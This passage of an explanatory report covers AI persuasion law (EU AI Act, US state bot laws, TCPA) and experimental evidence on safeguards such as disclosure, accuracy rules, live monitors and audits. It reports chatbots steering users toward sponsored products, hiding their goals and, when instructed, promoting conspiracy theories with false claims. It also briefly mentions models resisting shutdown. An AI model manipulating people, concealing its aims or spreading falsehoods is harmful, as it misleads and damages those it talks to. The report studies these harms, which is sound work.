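The harm condition excludes many cases. An AI that builds up a lonely person's trust over weeks and then takes their savings would clearly meet it. The chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored books probably wouldn't, because most readers were no worse off. The chatbot that recommended the slightly worse investment fund is harder to classify. It cost the investor in the earlier example about 2%, which is small for one person but adds up if a bank gives the same advice to a million customers.

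Article 50 of the EU AI Act is one of the few rules that depend on whether a system interacts with people. If it does, the provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious from the context. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this one, and it left the bans on manipulation in place.

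People who learn that they are talking to an AI may not learn what it is meant to get them to do. The book-shop chatbot could meet this part of Article 50 by introducing itself as an AI, without disclosing its instructions to promote certain titles. Other EU consumer laws restrict hidden advertising. Whether disclosures protect people is a separate question.

### US state laws

States have mostly focused on disclosure. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence a purchase or a vote. Using a bot doesn't violate the law if the bot clearly discloses that it is one. The intent requirement makes violations harder to prove, and the law covers websites and apps rather than phone calls.

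Utah and Colorado passed broader disclosure laws in 2024. Saunders and Carter note that Utah's law required a business using generative AI in a spoken exchange to say so at the start of any transaction the law covered. So a state can require what the FCC only proposed, though a national campaign would then have to follow different rules in different states.

Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires a disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also give them a reminder at least every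 three hours. Both laws require procedures for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

Lawmakers recognised that a long exchange can affect people in ways that a single message doesn't, but they designed these laws around emotional dependence and self-harm, and generally left out ordinary customer-service bots. The laws usually wouldn't cover a shopping assistant or a campaign's texting bot, even one far more persuasive than a companion app.

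None of these state laws specifically bans an AI from adjusting its tactics to a person's reactions, which is the feedback loop Rosenberg considers the main danger. The EU's ban on manipulation could cover this in harmful cases, but it would apply equally to an AI that used the same manipulative tactic on everyone.

| Channel | Main rule | What triggers it | Does interactivity matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
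| Recorded or AI call to a US mobile phone | TCPA: prior express consent | An artificial or prerecorded voice | No |
| Non-commercial recorded or AI call to a US landline | No consent needed; three calls in 30 days, with an opt-out | An artificial or prerecorded voice, with nothing for sale | No |
| AI text conversation with a US voter | TCPA: prior express consent | An autodialer, which texting from a list usually avoids | No |
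| Call that a person makes to a US company | No TCPA consent rule; FTC rules cover some sales calls | For the FTC rules, certain kinds of sale | No |
| Chat on a website or app in California | Bot law: no deception about being a bot | Intent to mislead in order to influence a sale or vote | Partly: the bot must communicate or interact with a person online |
| Companion chatbot in New York or California | Disclosure and suicide-prevention duties | A continuing humanlike relationship | Yes |
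| Marketing call in Britain | Consent if automated; opt-out if live | Recorded matter or live speech | Possibly: the wording is unclear for AI |
| Marketing text in Britain | Consent, with exceptions such as existing customers | Marketing sent to an individual | No |
| Any AI system in the EU | AI Act, Article 5: ban on harmful manipulation | Distorted decisions and likely significant harm | No |
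| AI that interacts with people in the EU | AI Act, Article 50: people must know it is AI | Direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Yes |

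## Safeguards for interactive persuasion and the evidence for them

Most laws written for chatbots require the chatbot to disclose that it is AI. In experiments, that disclosure barely changes how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, while disclosing the chatbot's instructions cuts the effect by about half. Other safeguards have much less evidence, and some have none. A safeguard can still be worth having even if it doesn't reduce persuasion, because people may want to decide for themselves whether to talk to a persuasive machine.

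### Saying "this is an AI"

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount static messages when told that an AI wrote them. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two points in either direction.

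Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test in live conversation the week before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. Support rose by 13.1 points in that group, compared with 12.6 among people who saw no label.

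Almost everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, but it gave them little new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot. A label should matter more when people would otherwise think they were dealing with a human, as in the loan-renewal calls, where early disclosure cut sales sharply.

Some earlier studies reviewed by Noels and colleagues did find that people responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written. For example, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities to ones with an AI label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that, so people can evidently be persuaded by a message even when they think less of it.

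The better argument for the label is consent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people consider AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach. Those who object can refuse it only if they know it comes from an AI. The label adds only a few words. Its main drawback is that a company can comply while hiding its aims, and regulators may then treat the problem as solved.

### Disclosing the sponsor and the goal

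A third group in the British experiment saw the same AI label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a named position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide that goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, which was 6.8 points less than with the label alone (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). These participants didn't cut their conversations short, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

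Naming the sponsor probably didn't make the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no label had reason to expect a one-sided case. The quoted instructions may have worked because they were so specific, or because people disliked the order to conceal the goal. The experiment tested the instructions only as a whole, so it can't separate these explanations.

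A more general warning also reduces persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37 to 59%). This was a reduction of only about two points, because the chats moved people less to begin with. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue had no detectable further benefit.

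The general warning has the practical advantage of not depending on the persuader's cooperation. A scammer won't disclose a hidden goal, but an election authority or a phone company can still warn people. Trust in AI did not fall significantly after the warning, so it doesn't seem to have made people suspicious of everything a chatbot tells them.

Disclosure has worked less well elsewhere. "Sponsored" labels made no reliable difference in the book-selling experiment, and investors followed bad advice despite knowing that the bank had an interest in their choice. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect on conspiracy beliefs by an estimated 1.8 points out of about 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Warnings may lead people to discount one-sided political argument more than direct evidence against a factual belief.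 That would be useful, but testing it requires showing people the same warning before they talk to either accurate or misleading chatbots.

Campaigns have a reason to resist disclosing their instructions. People who saw the instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest charity could suffer the same damage. The disclosure is also only as reliable as the organisation that writes it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain the logic of any targeting that uses personal data. Even a good disclosure may lose its effect once people have seen it dozens of times.

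### Consent, stopping and reaching a human

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to an attempt to leave with another argument or an appeal to guilt. Specific consent would let people agree to AI conversations separately from recorded reminders. A right to stop would require the system to end the conversation as soon as the person asks, without a final attempt to persuade. A right to reach a human would give people who still need something from the organisation another way to leave the AI conversation.

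No published experiment seems to have measured how these rights would affect persuasion. The right to stop may do little for people who stay. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants end the conversation after two turns, yet the median conversation lasted six. Those participants were paid volunteers, and voters who hadn't asked for the conversation would probably leave sooner.

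Reaching a human can increase the pressure on a person. Borrowers in the Chinese debt-collection study made more promises to human callers than to the AI, and kept more of them. A human helps most when the AI has made a mistake or can't do what the person wants, such as closing an account. Keeping staff available costs money, and a small campaign might have no one free when a person asks for a human.

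Asking for consent at the start of the conversation would be harder to overlook than a tick box, and the usual objection to consent rules is that people tick boxes without reading them. It would also reduce the number of conversations, which could affect a campaign's total influence more than any change in what the chatbot says.

### Accuracy duties and live checks

A conversational AI can make a new false claim in every exchange, and listeners are poor at spotting false claims. A duty of accuracy would make whoever builds or runs the system responsible for them.

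Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie in one experiment and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
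|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The accuracy instruction removed more than half of the harmful effect and left most of the useful one. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The groups compared were recruited separately, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised test of the instruction, but the drop in the harmful effect is far too large for recruitment differences to be a likely explanation.

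True claims can still mislead. Under the accuracy rule, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by about five points. The model could pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them. An accuracy duty would probably be a weaker safeguard in ordinary politics, because either side of an argument about taxes can find plenty of true things to say, whereas nearly all the conspiracy theories were false and so the facts favoured one side.

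A second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims also worked, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately, and a company ordered to correct its chatbot's errors months later might struggle to reach the same people.

Another option is a monitor that runs alongside the chat. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that looks for tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. It is separate from the chatbot, and its model could eventually run on the user's computer, which would keep the conversation private. They tested it with 150 people who used a chatbot that tried to steer them as they planned a trip and prepared a work presentation.

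Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warning them as soon as the tool detected a tactic reduced this to 53.7%. Requiring them to respond to each warning in writing seemed to help less (63.0%), and briefing them beforehand made no reliable difference. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. A live fact-checker could work in a similar way, but this tool looked for manipulative tactics and didn't check whether claims were true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite evidence that a faulty monitor can steer people away from accurate content. In politics, people would also disagree about who should run the fact-checker.

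### Limits on length and speed

Limiting the AI to a debater's message length and typing speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. A regulator could impose similar limits on campaign chatbots, although none appears to have tried. This idea is inferred from an experiment designed to explain why AI persuades. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much either limit matters alone.

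A milder limit might achieve nothing. In *Just the facts*, an instruction to be brief cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18, but the effect on conspiracy beliefs did not fall detectably. Limiting the number of turns may not help much either. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101%). That experiment concerned debunking, and a single message may keep less of the effect on other subjects.

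Enforcement would need software that cuts off or delays messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues used only prompts to set the length of each reply, the replies matched the target only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A campaign could also evade a word limit by linking to a long web page.

Deliberately slowing replies would also harm useful conversations. A patient asking whether two medicines are safe together shouldn't have to wait for an answer. Slowing only political or sales messages would avoid some of this harm, but someone would have to decide when a helpful answer had become a sales pitch.

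### Personal data and emotion detection

Banning campaigns from giving chatbots voter profiles would probably reduce persuasion very little, since knowing about people in advance added less than half a point in the British experiments. Privacy is a better reason for such a ban. But people reveal so much while chatting that, to protect privacy, the ban would also have to limit what information the system keeps afterwards and who can buy that information.

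Emotion detection could be more powerful. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations where it received the measurements and 12 of the 46 where it didn't. Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot that received the measurements 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

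This somewhat supports Rosenberg's worry about feedback, but the readings may not explain the result, because the chatbot with sensing also had extra instructions and asked fewer questions. Giving it the same instructions but another person's heart rate would show whether it was responding to the individual. Until someone runs that test with more people, the case for a ban rests mainly on caution and privacy.

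Restricting such sensors would do little harm while few campaigns have access to them. A complete ban would do more, because a health coach might use the same signals to notice stress or fatigue. A narrower rule could forbid hidden sensing for persuasion and allow sensing the user has chosen. Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect how the system adapts to them and offering a mode without sensing.

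### Transcripts and outside audits

Regulators can judge a robocall from one recording, but to judge a conversational AI they would need a large sample of transcripts, the system's instructions, and a record of which model version produced each reply. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs.

Even with the logs, an auditor may not be able to spot a problem from a single conversation. If a bank's chatbot recommends a fund that pays the bank a commission, for example, the fund may also suit the customer. To check for bias, the auditor could run 500 test conversations with identical customers, change only which fund pays the commission, and see whether the recommendations change. Similar tests could check whether a campaign's chatbot makes conflicting promises to different groups of voters.

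Software can do much of the reading in an audit. Costello and colleagues automatically rated the accuracy of 95,707 claims across three of their experiments. Manipulation is harder to judge because an auditor has to decide whether a tactic bypassed someone's reasoning. People would still need to review any serious accusation.

Privacy is the main objection to audits, because political and medical conversations contain details that people wouldn't want a company or a regulator to keep. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from the debater study, because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Auditors could reduce both risks by working on the company's own systems and deleting records after a fixed period. No trials have tested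 these measures yet, so it isn't known how much audits would change companies' behaviour.

### Testing and rules at AI companies

AI developers can test a model's ability to manipulate before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The experiments with one-sided cards are part of this testing.

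The company still described the threshold as "exploratory" in March 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the version published that April, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent document. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

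The company's models still had safeguards after that decision. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. A company's list of tracked risks is therefore a poor guide to how its models behave, at least on this task. The result also shows that developers can build a capable model that largely refuses to promote false beliefs.

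AI companies also restrict how political campaigns use their models. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its broader ban on campaign content in September 2025 but continued to prohibit voter targeting. These policies can't stop a campaign from running a downloadable model on its own computers, and outsiders can't easily tell how strictly companies enforce them.

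The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes testing more uniform. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, among other risks, and the code specifically mentions influence over several turns. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They want tests to count a model's manipulative attempts as well, because developers can measure these reliably before release.

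Testing before release is also limited because a developer can measure what its model is capable of but can't foresee every sales script that the organisations deploying it will write. In the book-selling experiment, the instruction to persuade mattered far more than the choice of model. Rules for developers therefore can't replace rules for the companies and campaigns that use their models.

### The case against strict limits

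In the United States, political speech has strong constitutional protection, and a campaign probably doesn't lose it by using software to speak to voters. Voters also have an interest in hearing arguments. Club for Growth made the free-speech argument when it asked the FCC to relax the consent rule for political calls.

The objection is much stronger against some safeguards than others. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending partly because they reduced the quantity of political expression. A limit on a chatbot's words would reduce it more directly. An accuracy duty for campaigns would also be hard to defend, since the Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that false statements don't automatically lose First Amendment protection. Governments have much more freedom to punish fraud and deceptive selling.

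Disclosure and consent rules are easier to defend. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Court upheld rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsors, and in 2020 it left the TCPA's restrictions on automated calls in place. But in Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), it struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. A law that forced a campaign's chatbot to recite its instructions could face a similar objection. A public warning from an election authority avoids this problem, because the campaign doesn't have to say anything.

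Strict limits could also prevent useful persuasion. In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, conversations with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. People may need such conversations repeatedly, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports no lasting improvement in their ability to judge claims. The concern about strict limits is weaker for vaccination, where chatbots did no better than official leaflets.

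Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. It could also concentrate influence in the companies that supply the models, if they decide which positions their systems will argue for. Letting developers refuse political work therefore risks giving them more political influence, even if each refusal seems sensible.

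The accuracy rule is attractive because it weakened false persuasion much more than it weakened debunking. Length limits don't distinguish between false and accurate persuasion. Warnings fall between the two, because the evidence that they spare accurate persuasion comes from one experiment that could detect only a large drop in its effect.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they reduce unwanted influence, not by how desirable they are. For example, a right to end a conversation needs little experimental support, and a length limit with good evidence could still be a bad law.

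| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosing the AI's instructions, or warning that AI can be told to persuade | Three randomised experiments with 4,708 people | Political persuasion fell by about half |
| 2 | Accuracy duty | Comparison of separate experiments on conspiracy theories | False persuasion fell by more than half; debunking held up |
| 3 | Strict limits on length and speed together | One large randomised experiment | Persuasion fell by about 30%, whether or not the claims were true |
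| 4 | Live warnings about manipulation | One randomised experiment with 150 people | Compliance fell by 18 percentage points |
| 5 | Limits on emotion detection | One experiment with 24 people | Sensing seemed to increase persuasion, for unclear reasons |
| 6 | Limits on personal data | Large randomised experiments on personalisation | Likely reduction of less than half a point |
| 7 | Specific consent, a right to stop, audits and testing before release | No trials of their effect on persuasion | Unknown |
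| 8 | AI label alone | Two randomised experiments with 3,101 people | No detectable reduction |
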